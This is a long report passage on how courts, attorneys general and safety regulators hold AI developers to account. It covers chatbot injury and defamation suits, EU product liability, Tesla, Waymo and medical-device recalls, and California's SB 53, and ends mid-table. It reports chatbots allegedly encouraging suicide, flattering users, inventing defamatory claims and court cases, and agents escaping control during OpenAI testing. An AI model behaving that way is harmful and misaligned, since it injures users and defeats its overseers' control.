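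Companies often change their products long before a court rules. In August 2025, a family sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided their teenage son to suicide. On 5 September, MLex (2025) reported that the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, had told OpenAI's board that recent deaths were "unacceptable" and that they would enforce the company's duty to deploy AI safely. Bonta later said he was "encouraged" by his talks with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the changes the company was making, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of September.

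The two officials had unusual leverage because they were reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure its business and could have opposed it. Bonta said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Few other developers need an attorney general's consent to reorganise. OpenAI had announced the parental controls before the officials sent their warning, so the family's lawsuit and the bad publicity probably did more to bring them about.

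It is also hard to credit investigators with the safeguards that OpenAI added after the Hugging Face breach. The company had published its technical report and paused some training by the end of August. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) shows that Bonta served his first subpoena about a month later. The investigation did clearly add information, including the figure of 80 losses of control.

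The FTC may obtain more. On 30 September, Reuters reported that an official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so the breach cannot have been the original reason for it. The confirmation does not mean that the agency has found a violation.

Officials reacted fastest to Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. In early January 2026, people were using it on the social network X to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. On 9 January, xAI limited image generation on X to paying users. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and on 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation. Bonta opened his own on 14 January, and the same day X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing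 clothes. Two days later, Bonta ordered xAI to stop producing sexualised images of people without their consent. The European Commission opened proceedings before the end of the month.

These officials relied largely on laws about online platforms and sexual images, so the episode is weaker evidence about deception and nuisance law. But it shows that a company can restrict a feature within days when several governments act at once. Reuters journalists who tested Grok later that month still obtained sexualised images from most of their requests, even after telling it that the people pictured had not agreed. Officials relying only on the company's announcement would have wrongly thought the problem was solved.

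### Failures that nobody reports

Three settlements over accuracy within a year could mean that few AI companies exaggerate or that enforcers rarely check. If 1,000 companies make false claims, and enforcers notice 2% of them and act on half of those, they will bring ten cases. They will also bring ten if only 500 companies make false claims but enforcers notice 4% and still act on half. The number of orders in force can also change without any product becoming more or less reliable, as it did when the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr.

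Some kinds of failure are also easier to detect than others. Anyone can buy a text detector and test it on writing whose origin they know. But only OpenAI could count how often its agents escaped during testing, and Services Australia did not know about the intrusion into its Medicare portal until OpenAI told it. Enforcement records will therefore overrepresent failures that customers can see relative to those that happen inside a laboratory.

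Agencies could partly correct this by testing a random sample of products instead of waiting for complaints. If the FTC checked 60 randomly chosen accuracy claims and found 12 to be false, it could estimate that 20% of such claims were false, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 32%. Repeating the tests each year would show whether companies were becoming more honest. These tests would not cover companies that publish no accuracy figures, and there may be more such companies if lawyers decide that publishing nothing is safer.

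## Private lawsuits over injury and error

People harmed by an AI system can sue its developer without waiting for an attorney general to act. They often already have the key evidence, because their accounts contain the chatbot's answers. But they have more to prove than a state does, because they usually have to show a real injury and trace it to something the company did.

By late November 2026, courts had ruled for an airline passenger whom a chatbot had misled about a refund, and against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. Some suits over deaths and serious injuries had settled, but most were still at an early stage, and no jury appears to have returned a verdict in any of them.

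### What a claimant has to prove

The rules differ between countries and between American states, but four kinds of claim come up most often:

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | What makes it hard with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company owed a duty of care and fell short of it, which caused the injury | Courts have no settled standard for how carefully a developer should test a chatbot |
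| Defective design | The product's design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury; in many states, also that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger | A chatbot may not count as a product, and its answers vary |
| Negligent misrepresentation | The company carelessly made a false statement, and the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost by it | The company may have warned users not to rely on the answers |
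| Defamation | The company communicated a false and damaging statement about the claimant to someone else, and was at fault | No employee wrote the statement or knew of it |

In most civil cases, the claimant has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose that heavy use of a chatbot raised the suicide rate in a group of vulnerable people from 10 to 15 per 100,000. The chatbot would have caused 5 of every 15 deaths. A family with only this statistic could show just a one-in-three chance that the chatbot caused their relative's death, so they would lose. Every other family would lose for the same reason, and the company would pay nothing for the deaths it had caused. Statistics alone could win a case only if the chatbot more than doubled the rate.

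Families therefore rely on chat logs, which both sides can quote. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025, and his parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI replies that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also blames his "misuse" of the product, as Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports. His history gives OpenAI a serious argument that ChatGPT did not cause his death. The referrals help it less, since they suggest that its system repeatedly detected the danger and let the conversations continue.

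When a user hurts someone else, the developer can argue that it could not have foreseen the crime. OpenAI makes this argument about the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument is harder to make in a stalking case from April 2026, because the woman who sued had already reported the user to OpenAI by name. In her complaint, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), she says she told the company that he was using ChatGPT in ways its Usage Policies prohibited. A voluntary policy can therefore help a claimant show what the company considered dangerous.

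### Better designs and varying answers

The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in October 2026. She died after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a 25-day schedule for coming off her seizure medicine. Her parents cite another OpenAI document, the rulebook it calls the Model Spec. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that the Model Spec contains a rule against reproducing copyrighted text, which users cannot override, but gives its guidance on regulated medical advice less authority. The parents argue that a safer design was available because OpenAI could have made prescription advice off-limits in the same way.

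OpenAI would struggle to argue that it does not know how to write such a rule, but it has stronger arguments about the rule's effects. Wan used GPT-4o, which often broke the spec in OpenAI's own test, so a stricter rule might not have saved her without a separate filter to enforce it. A complete ban would also withhold good advice, and OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. A narrower ban on schedules for stopping prescribed medicine would withhold much less of that advice. In California, where many of these suits are, once a claimant shows that a design caused the injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

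Developers also argue that a chatbot has no fixed design to judge, because it answers differently each time. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google made this argument in May in a case over a user's suicide. The argument is a good one about evidence, because a dangerous answer can be hard to reproduce. If a model gives one once in 200 tries, an expert who repeats the prompt 100 times has about a 61% chance of never seeing it. The developer may also have withdrawn the model, as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its consumer app the day after Wan died.

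The argument that a system fails only occasionally is weaker as a defence on the merits. Brakes that fail at one stop in 200 are defective. A saved conversation can prove the failure happened, and the developer's records can show how often it happens to other people. Claimants need a court order to get those records, which is one reason early rulings on whether a case may proceed matter so much.

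### Two false statements

Jake Moffatt's claim against Air Canada avoided nearly all of these problems. The tribunal found that the airline owed him a duty of care as a customer and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The correct policy was one click away, but the tribunal found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot's answer because customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. His loss was the difference between the fares he paid and the bereavement fares.

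Nobody had to explain how the chatbot worked or how it could have been built better. Moffatt did not need to identify its supplier either, because he sued the airline that used it. An airline that has to pay for a chatbot's mistakes can demand a more accurate one from its supplier. But the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and paying a few hundred dollars to each customer who sues may cost an airline less than fixing the chatbot.

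In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), by contrast, a Georgia trial court rejected a radio host's defamation claim without a trial. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT produced a fictional version in which the group accused the host, Mark Walters, of embezzling its money. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

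The judge gave several reasons, each enough to defeat the claim. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link he gave it, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it met the higher standard of fault required when the plaintiff is a public figure. He also had no damages to recover. Walters had argued in effect that OpenAI was careless because it released ChatGPT knowing that it made things up. The judge thought this argument would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been, and she gave weight to OpenAI's efforts to reduce mistakes.

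The ruling therefore does not establish that a disclaimer always protects a developer. Riehl had a copy of the real lawsuit and doubted the answer, but another reader might have believed and repeated it. If courts come to treat warnings as sufficient, though, defamation law will do little to make AI systems more reliable. Businesses like Air Canada are less able to rely on warnings, because a chatbot is not much use to customers if it tells them not to believe what it says about refunds.

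A Delaware judge let a stronger defamation claim go ahead on 24 July 2026. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI falsely described him as a sexual abuser with a criminal record. Google does not contend that the statements were true. Unlike Walters, Starbuck says people believed what they read and at least two of them approached him about it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026).

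Starbuck also relies on the chatbot's statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he cannot accuse the chatbot of habitually making false statements and then rely on this one. The objection is sensible, because a model that invents criminal records can also invent a statistic. The judge did not rule that the number was reliable, but at this stage she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour. Delaware also requires only that his allegations be conceivable, a lower standard than the plausibility that federal courts require. Claims Journal (2026) reports that she called the case "a new frontier for defamation law", but she left the new questions for later. If the case continues, Google's records may show how many people saw the statements.

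### Whether a chatbot app is a product

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google that October. The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, partly because strict liability applies only to products and they considered the app a service. The judge refused on 21 May 2025 (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). When ruling on their request, she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

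American courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, and they have rejected product liability claims over the content of violent video games and *Dungeons & Dragons*. But a Florida court had allowed a claim that the Lyft app distracted a driver and caused a crash, because the alleged fault was in the app rather than in any idea it conveyed. The Garcia judge made the same distinction, treating the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The design claims included its failure to confirm users' ages, its human mannerisms and the lack of any way to exclude indecent content.

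Many failures of reliability fall on both sides of that line. A dangerous medical answer consists of words, but the developer's training choices affected how likely it was. The ruling did not have to settle such a case. Until another court does, claimants will find it easier to challenge a missing age check than a wrong answer, which gives developers more reason to add controls around a model than to make the model more accurate.

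The judge also considered whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech, and wrote that she was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage. AWKO Law's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant* overstates this by claiming that she rejected the free speech defence entirely.

Google's part in the case shows how far liability might extend along a supply chain. Google had not released the app, but Garcia alleged that its staff had worried about an earlier version of the technology in 2021, and that it later supplied computing services tailored to the start-up's needs. The judge found these allegations enough for a claim that Google had aided and abetted the harm. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the judge could not yet consider evidence of what Google had done since 2021 to correct the problems.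 If later courts agree with her, cloud companies will have reason to ask about the safety of the products they help to run.

AWKO Law reports that Character.AI and Google settled Garcia's case and four related ones in January 2026, so no jury will decide who was at fault. The ruling does not bind other judges, and OpenAI still maintains that ChatGPT is not a product. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company said so in October, when it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the university shooting.

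### The injury suits in 2026

The largest group of cases is in San Francisco. In February 2026, the Superior Court ordered that a single judge handle twelve suits against OpenAI together, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) cites the claimants' breakdown of eight of them. Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

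The campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits on 16 October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. In July, a Florida pastor also sued OpenAI, alleging that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

Google faces similar claims. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reports that a father sued in March, alleging that Gemini encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life. In November, the parents of a 13-year-old sued over conversations with Gemini on her school-issued laptop. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* notes that the parents also use California's new companion chatbot law, so not all these cases depend on general law alone.

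A judge can let a lawsuit proceed without deciding whether the defendant is liable. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg allowed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI to go ahead. The suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* explains that the dispute was about whether the federal court should wait for related cases in California's state courts. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective or had caused either death.

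Recent social media cases suggest that claims about design can win. Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found in 2026 that Meta's products had harmed children. A New Mexico judge then added more than $500 million to a $375 million award and ordered Meta to overhaul its products for young users, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026). Meta is appealing. The state brought the New Mexico case, and private claimants may find it harder to get an order covering every user. Each harmful chatbot answer is also different, which gives developers a defence that Meta lacks, or at least makes the question harder for a jury.

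### What changed after people sued

Developers have changed several products since the first injury suits, and the dates give some idea of why:

| Date | Change | Events shortly before it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces new protections for minors | Garcia sues the same day |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update that made ChatGPT too flattering | Users complain; no family has yet sued OpenAI over a death |
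| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The Raines sue, two attorneys general issue a warning, and the Senate holds a hearing |
| November 2025 | Character.AI stops under-18s from having open-ended chats | More families sue, the FTC opens an inquiry, and California passes its companion chatbot law |
| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages so that it can restrict what teenagers see | The same pressures as for parental controls |
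| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from its consumer app | The court groups the ChatGPT cases together; newer models have been on sale for months |

The parental controls are the change most closely tied to a lawsuit. OpenAI announced them on 26 August, the day the Raines sued and three weeks before parents, including Garcia (2025), testified to the Senate. But such a feature takes more than a day to design, so OpenAI had probably started work already. The suit may have brought the announcement forward without being the original reason for it. The same is true of Character.AI's announcement in 2024.

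OpenAI withdrew the flattering update for other reasons, within about a week of releasing it. Lawdragon's *The Attorney Who's Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades* (2026) quotes the company's description of the model as "overly supportive but disingenuous". User complaints can evidently make a developer act faster than a court can. Commercial reasons may also explain why OpenAI retired GPT-4o, which it had first tried to replace in August 2025, before the Raines sued.

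Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors is better evidence of outside pressure, because the company gave up part of its audience. But the ban came more than a year after Garcia sued and only weeks after California passed its law, so the lawsuit was at most one of several causes.

None of this shows that the models fail less often. Parental controls work only if a parent sets them up, and they would not have helped Wan or the three adults among the five people who died in the San Francisco cases. To find out whether the products became safer, researchers would have to run the same simulated conversations on the versions from before and after each change.

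Courts can act quickly when a problem is narrow. In the stalking case, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked and to give his chat logs to the woman's lawyers within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order protected her from one user of one product but did not change the model.

### Lawyers who cite invented cases

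Courts are unusually quick to punish lawyers who file documents citing cases that a chatbot made up. The opposing lawyer has a strong reason to check the citations, the judge can confirm the error in minutes, and the person responsible has signed the document. Detection is likely and the penalty comes soon, which meets the earlier condition for when complying is in someone's interest. Deterrence should therefore be more likely to work here than against other AI failures.

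In the best-known early case, a New York judge in 2023 fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over citations that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It grew from about 120 cases in late May 2025 to 509 by early November, and passed 1,000 in the first months of 2026. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama disqualified three lawyers from a case, reasoning that fines and embarrassment were plainly not enough.

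She may be right, but the count cannot prove it. More lawyers use AI every year, judges and opponents now know to look for invented cases, and Charlotin adds older decisions as people send them to him. If recorded cases rose fourfold while AI-written filings rose sixfold and the chance of detection doubled, the rate of invented citations per AI-written filing would have fallen by two thirds. Checking every citation in a random sample of filings would give a real rate, and it would take little work because legal databases already list the genuine cases.

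Many people in the database represented themselves, so the threat of losing a licence could not have deterred them, and they may not have known that chatbots invent cases. Courts also sanction the person who filed the document, not the company whose model wrote it. Sanctions can lead lawyers to check their citations, but they put little direct pressure on developers to make models more accurate.

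### Europe's new product liability law

The European Union has removed some of the obstacles that claimants face in the United States. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly defines software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, while older ones remain under rules from 1985. Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the company was careless.

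The directive also makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume them once the claimant shows they are likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. These rules would most help a family without access to a model's training data or test results.

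Another change is that a developer can be liable after release for a defect caused by its own update, or by its failure to supply a security update, as long as the product is still under its control. The developer remains just as liable to the injured person if an attacker exploits the defect. So a company that learns of a jailbreak that could cause injury would take a legal risk by leaving it unfixed. A developer can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict that defence.

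The directive does not cover many of the failures in this area. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss. A European claimant in Moffatt's or Walters's position would need to bring another kind of claim.

Wrong advice is a harder case because the directive's preamble says that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice applied a similar principle in 2021, after an Austrian newspaper's health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. OpenAI could compare ChatGPT's medical answers to that column. A claimant could reply that a newspaper only carries advice someone has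 written, whereas ChatGPT is software that generates it. Courts will have to decide which argument is better.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to get evidence and prove causation in some of the remaining claims, those based on fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected no agreement on the proposal, and withdrew it later that year. Those claims therefore still depend on the separate laws of 27 countries.

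The Product Liability Directive also depends on national laws, because an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into their own legislation. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved a bill in December 2025. In a country that is late, judges must interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, but they cannot rewrite that law.

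## Recalls of AI in cars and medical devices

Regulators of cars and medical devices sometimes check whether a company has fixed a failure, which courts seldom do after ordering a company to pay for one. Both kinds of product now use AI, and both are covered by decades-old safety laws. Companies must report certain failures, officials can investigate them, and a recall leaves a public record that researchers can compare with what happened next.

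### How a car recall works

An American carmaker that finds a safety defect must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and repair the defect for free. If the defect is in software, the company can often send the repair over the internet. This still counts as a recall, so the company must describe the defect publicly and report how many vehicles have received the repair.

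Since June 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance systems. Companies generally have one to five days to report a crash after learning of it, according to Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026). According to NHTSA (2026), a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later.

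Tesla has been slower to report crashes. In August 2025, NHTSA began an audit after finding that Tesla had submitted several reports months after the crashes. In a later investigation, NHTSA (2026) described a fatal crash on 28 November 2023 that Tesla did not report until 27 June 2024. The deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash, so the seven-month gap does not prove that Tesla broke the rule, but such delays can make counts of recent crashes too low.

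### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autopilot keeps a Tesla in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021, after eleven crashes at places where emergency vehicles had stopped. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 of them because the evidence was insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated (NHTSA, *Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). The remaining 467 included 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died.

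Investigators concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react in 59 of the 109 crashes in which a Tesla hit something ahead and investigators could determine when the hazard would have been visible. The agency described the problem as "foreseeable misuse". OpenAI has cited a user's misuse of ChatGPT in its defence, but under vehicle safety law a design that invites predictable misuse can itself be a defect.

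On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 American vehicles with Autopilot. It wrote in its recall report that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but would carry out the recall to resolve the investigation. This is unusually good evidence that a legal power changed a company's behavior.

Tesla's Autopilot update made warnings larger on some models and monitored drivers more strictly in certain situations. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an option to switch on steering and cruise control with a single pull of a lever, so that cancelling either would cancel both.

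About 90% of the recalled vehicles had the update by the first quarterly report, and 98.8% had it by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls that require a dealer visit rarely reach so many owners, but updated cars can still crash in the same way as before.

### Whether the Tesla update worked

NHTSA closed its investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect, on the same day. It had already found 20 crashes of cars with the update:

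| Type of crash | Original investigation | Cars with the update, by spring 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The car hit a vehicle, object or person ahead | 211 | 9 |
| The car lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 6 |
| The driver accidentally cancelled the steering but not the cruise control | 111 | 5 |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The proportions of crash types barely changed after the update. Crashes into something ahead made up 45% of the total both before and after. If the update had fixed only one type of crash, that type's share should have fallen, although 20 crashes are too few to rule out such a fix.

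The table cannot show whether crashes became rarer overall. In roughly the year to August 2023, investigators found 216 crashes of these three types, or about 17 a month. The 20 later crashes happened over at most four and a half months, which is four or five a month. The monthly rate appears to have fallen by about three quarters, but the second count was preliminary, Tesla was still installing the update, and some reports may have arrived late.

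A fair comparison requires the number of miles driven. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) asked Tesla for weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. The number of crashes is also uncertain, because Tesla receives automatic crash data mostly when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes.

NHTSA's other evidence pointed to weaknesses in the remedy. When its testers covered the driver-facing camera, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. The single-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change the setting while driving. NHTSA also wanted to know why the recall didn't include updates Tesla had released to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes.

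Better warnings may have a limited effect. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised NHTSA, told Fortune (2024) that drivers can keep their eyes on the road while their minds are "a million miles away."

By late 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the query, NHTSA did not appear to have published a conclusion. The query was not among the five open federal investigations of Tesla that Money Talks News listed in April 2026, so its status is unclear. The case may mainly show that a regulator can take years to determine whether a software update worked, even with crash reports, a test laboratory and the power to demand mileage figures.

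NHTSA can also end an inquiry without settling whether there was a defect. In April 2026, it closed an inquiry into a Tesla feature that lets owners move their cars by phone, after the company updated the software. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the incidents were mostly minor knocks at low speed, and that the agency said closing the case did not rule out a defect. In July, the agency closed a four-year-old inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

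### Waymo and school buses

Waymo's recall concerned a simpler failure. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Some Waymo taxis slowed or stopped, then drove past the bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports of a case in Georgia. Waymo sent out a software fix between 5 and 17 November. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles, which put on record a repair they had already received.

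In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo listed 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. But the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The Washington Times (2025) reported at least three incidents after 17 November, when every car had the fix.

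On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query and wrote that most of the incidents in its investigation had happened after that date. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

Both statements can be true, and the update may have helped without solving the problem. If there were 20 incidents in the three months before the fix and 30 in the twelve months after it, most would have come after the fix, yet the monthly rate would have fallen by more than 60%. If Waymo's cars had also met twice as many school buses each month after the fix, the rate per encounter would have fallen by about 80%. NHTSA has not published the figures needed for this calculation.

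Waymo's count of citations can miss violations, because a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation and the police act on it. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Regular tests with a parked bus on a closed road would be more informative than either count.

The recurrence shows that the first update was incomplete, since the recall was meant to keep the cars stopped until the bus was ready. Waymo has since found other situations its software handled badly. It recalled vehicles in May 2026 because they might slow for a flooded lane on a fast road without stopping, and again in July because they might drive at speed into motorway construction zones.

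### How AI medical devices reach hospitals

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI-enabled medical devices by comparing them with older ones. Under this route, known as 510(k), a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the older one and raises no different questions of safety. The manufacturer often does not need to run a clinical trial.

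For example, a company could get clearance for software that detects bleeding in brain scans by testing it on stored scans and showing that it performs about as well as an earlier program. Those results might not predict how well the software works at a hospital with older scanners or different patients. If it found 95% of bleeds in the stored scans but only 85% at that hospital, it would miss 150 of every 1,000 bleeds there instead of 50.

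Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries the device may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. A recall may involve removing the device or correcting it where it is, for instance with new software.

### What the recall studies found

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a research letter in JAMA Health Forum in August 2025, examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the proportion for 510(k) devices in general.

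Most of the recalls involved devices for which the researchers found no reported clinical validation, meaning tests of how well a device performs on patients or their data. Missing validation is a plausible warning sign, because such tests could reveal faults before a hospital does, but this pattern does not prove that validation prevents recalls. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, possibly because their products are in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault.

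The figure for early recalls is also hard to interpret because many AI devices are new. A device authorised in 2024 had no time to be recalled in its fifth year, so a younger group would have a larger share of early recalls even if AI devices failed at the same ages as other devices. Comparing AI devices with other devices cleared in the same year would remove much of this problem.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in the same journal a month after the first study, covered 691 devices cleared by July 2023. It found that 40 of them (5.8%) had been recalled a total of 113 times, mainly because of software problems. It also counted 489 adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death. The two studies found similar recall rates, which suggests that they counted recalls correctly, but they cover many of the same devices, so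 the second does not independently confirm the first.

Neither rate measures reliability directly. A device can go without a recall because it works well, because few hospitals use it, or because nobody has noticed its mistakes. The studies also provide little evidence on whether the repairs worked. The FDA ends a recall when it concludes that the company has made reasonable efforts to correct or remove the product. Companies often check that customers received the notice and acted on it, which is easier than showing that the software now makes fewer errors.

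### What chatbot records lack

Waymo, NHTSA and the school district all agree that a car has failed if it passes a stopped school bus. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 lasted more than two weeks partly because Anthropic and the government had no agreed definition of a serious jailbreak. Some chatbot failures, such as inventing a court case or misstating an airline's refund policy, could be defined as clearly as passing a stopped school bus.

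A duty to report would also change what outsiders know and when. OpenAI knew of the Medicare intrusion for at least 29 days before it told the Australian government. A five-day deadline, like the one for reporting serious crashes, would have cut that delay by more than three weeks.

General law also doesn't require anyone to check a chatbot after it has been repaired. Anthropic itself produced the figure of more than 99% for its repair to Fable 5. A recall query would let officials demand the test data, run the test themselves and ask again a year later. This is useful because a company can be wrong about its own repair, as Waymo was when it thought it had solved the problem but incidents continued.

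### How far the comparison holds

AI in cars and medical devices has narrower uses than chatbots do. Software that reads brain scans has one main standard of correctness, whereas a chatbot may answer questions about medicine, law and refunds. A regulator could not define failure for every use of a chatbot, so it would have to start with the most dangerous or the most common ones.

Most recalls also concern failures that nobody was trying to cause, such as Waymo taxis passing school buses. With jailbreaks, attackers will look for a way around any fix.

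Physical harm is also easier to notice. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, while someone who receives bad advice may never learn that it was wrong. Chatbot developers can count conversations on their own services, much as carmakers count miles, but to calculate an error rate they would also need to know how many answers were wrong. They cannot count uses of downloaded models.

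General-purpose models change more often than cars or medical devices, and this is the hardest difference to deal with. Even Tesla adjusted parts of its remedy after releasing it, which made the remedy harder to evaluate. The FDA can approve a plan for certain future updates in advance, so the manufacturer doesn't need to seek clearance for each one, but this works best when the device keeps the same purpose. A chatbot developer may replace the whole model before an inquiry ends. Regulators could still apply the same test to each new version, just as Waymo's next driving system will have to stop for school buses.

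## Laws that make safety frameworks binding

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first American state law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The law offers a useful comparison with purely voluntary commitments because companies still write their own promises, and only the consequences of breaking them have changed.

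### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. In late 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models had passed the computing threshold.

The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the main duties:

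| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
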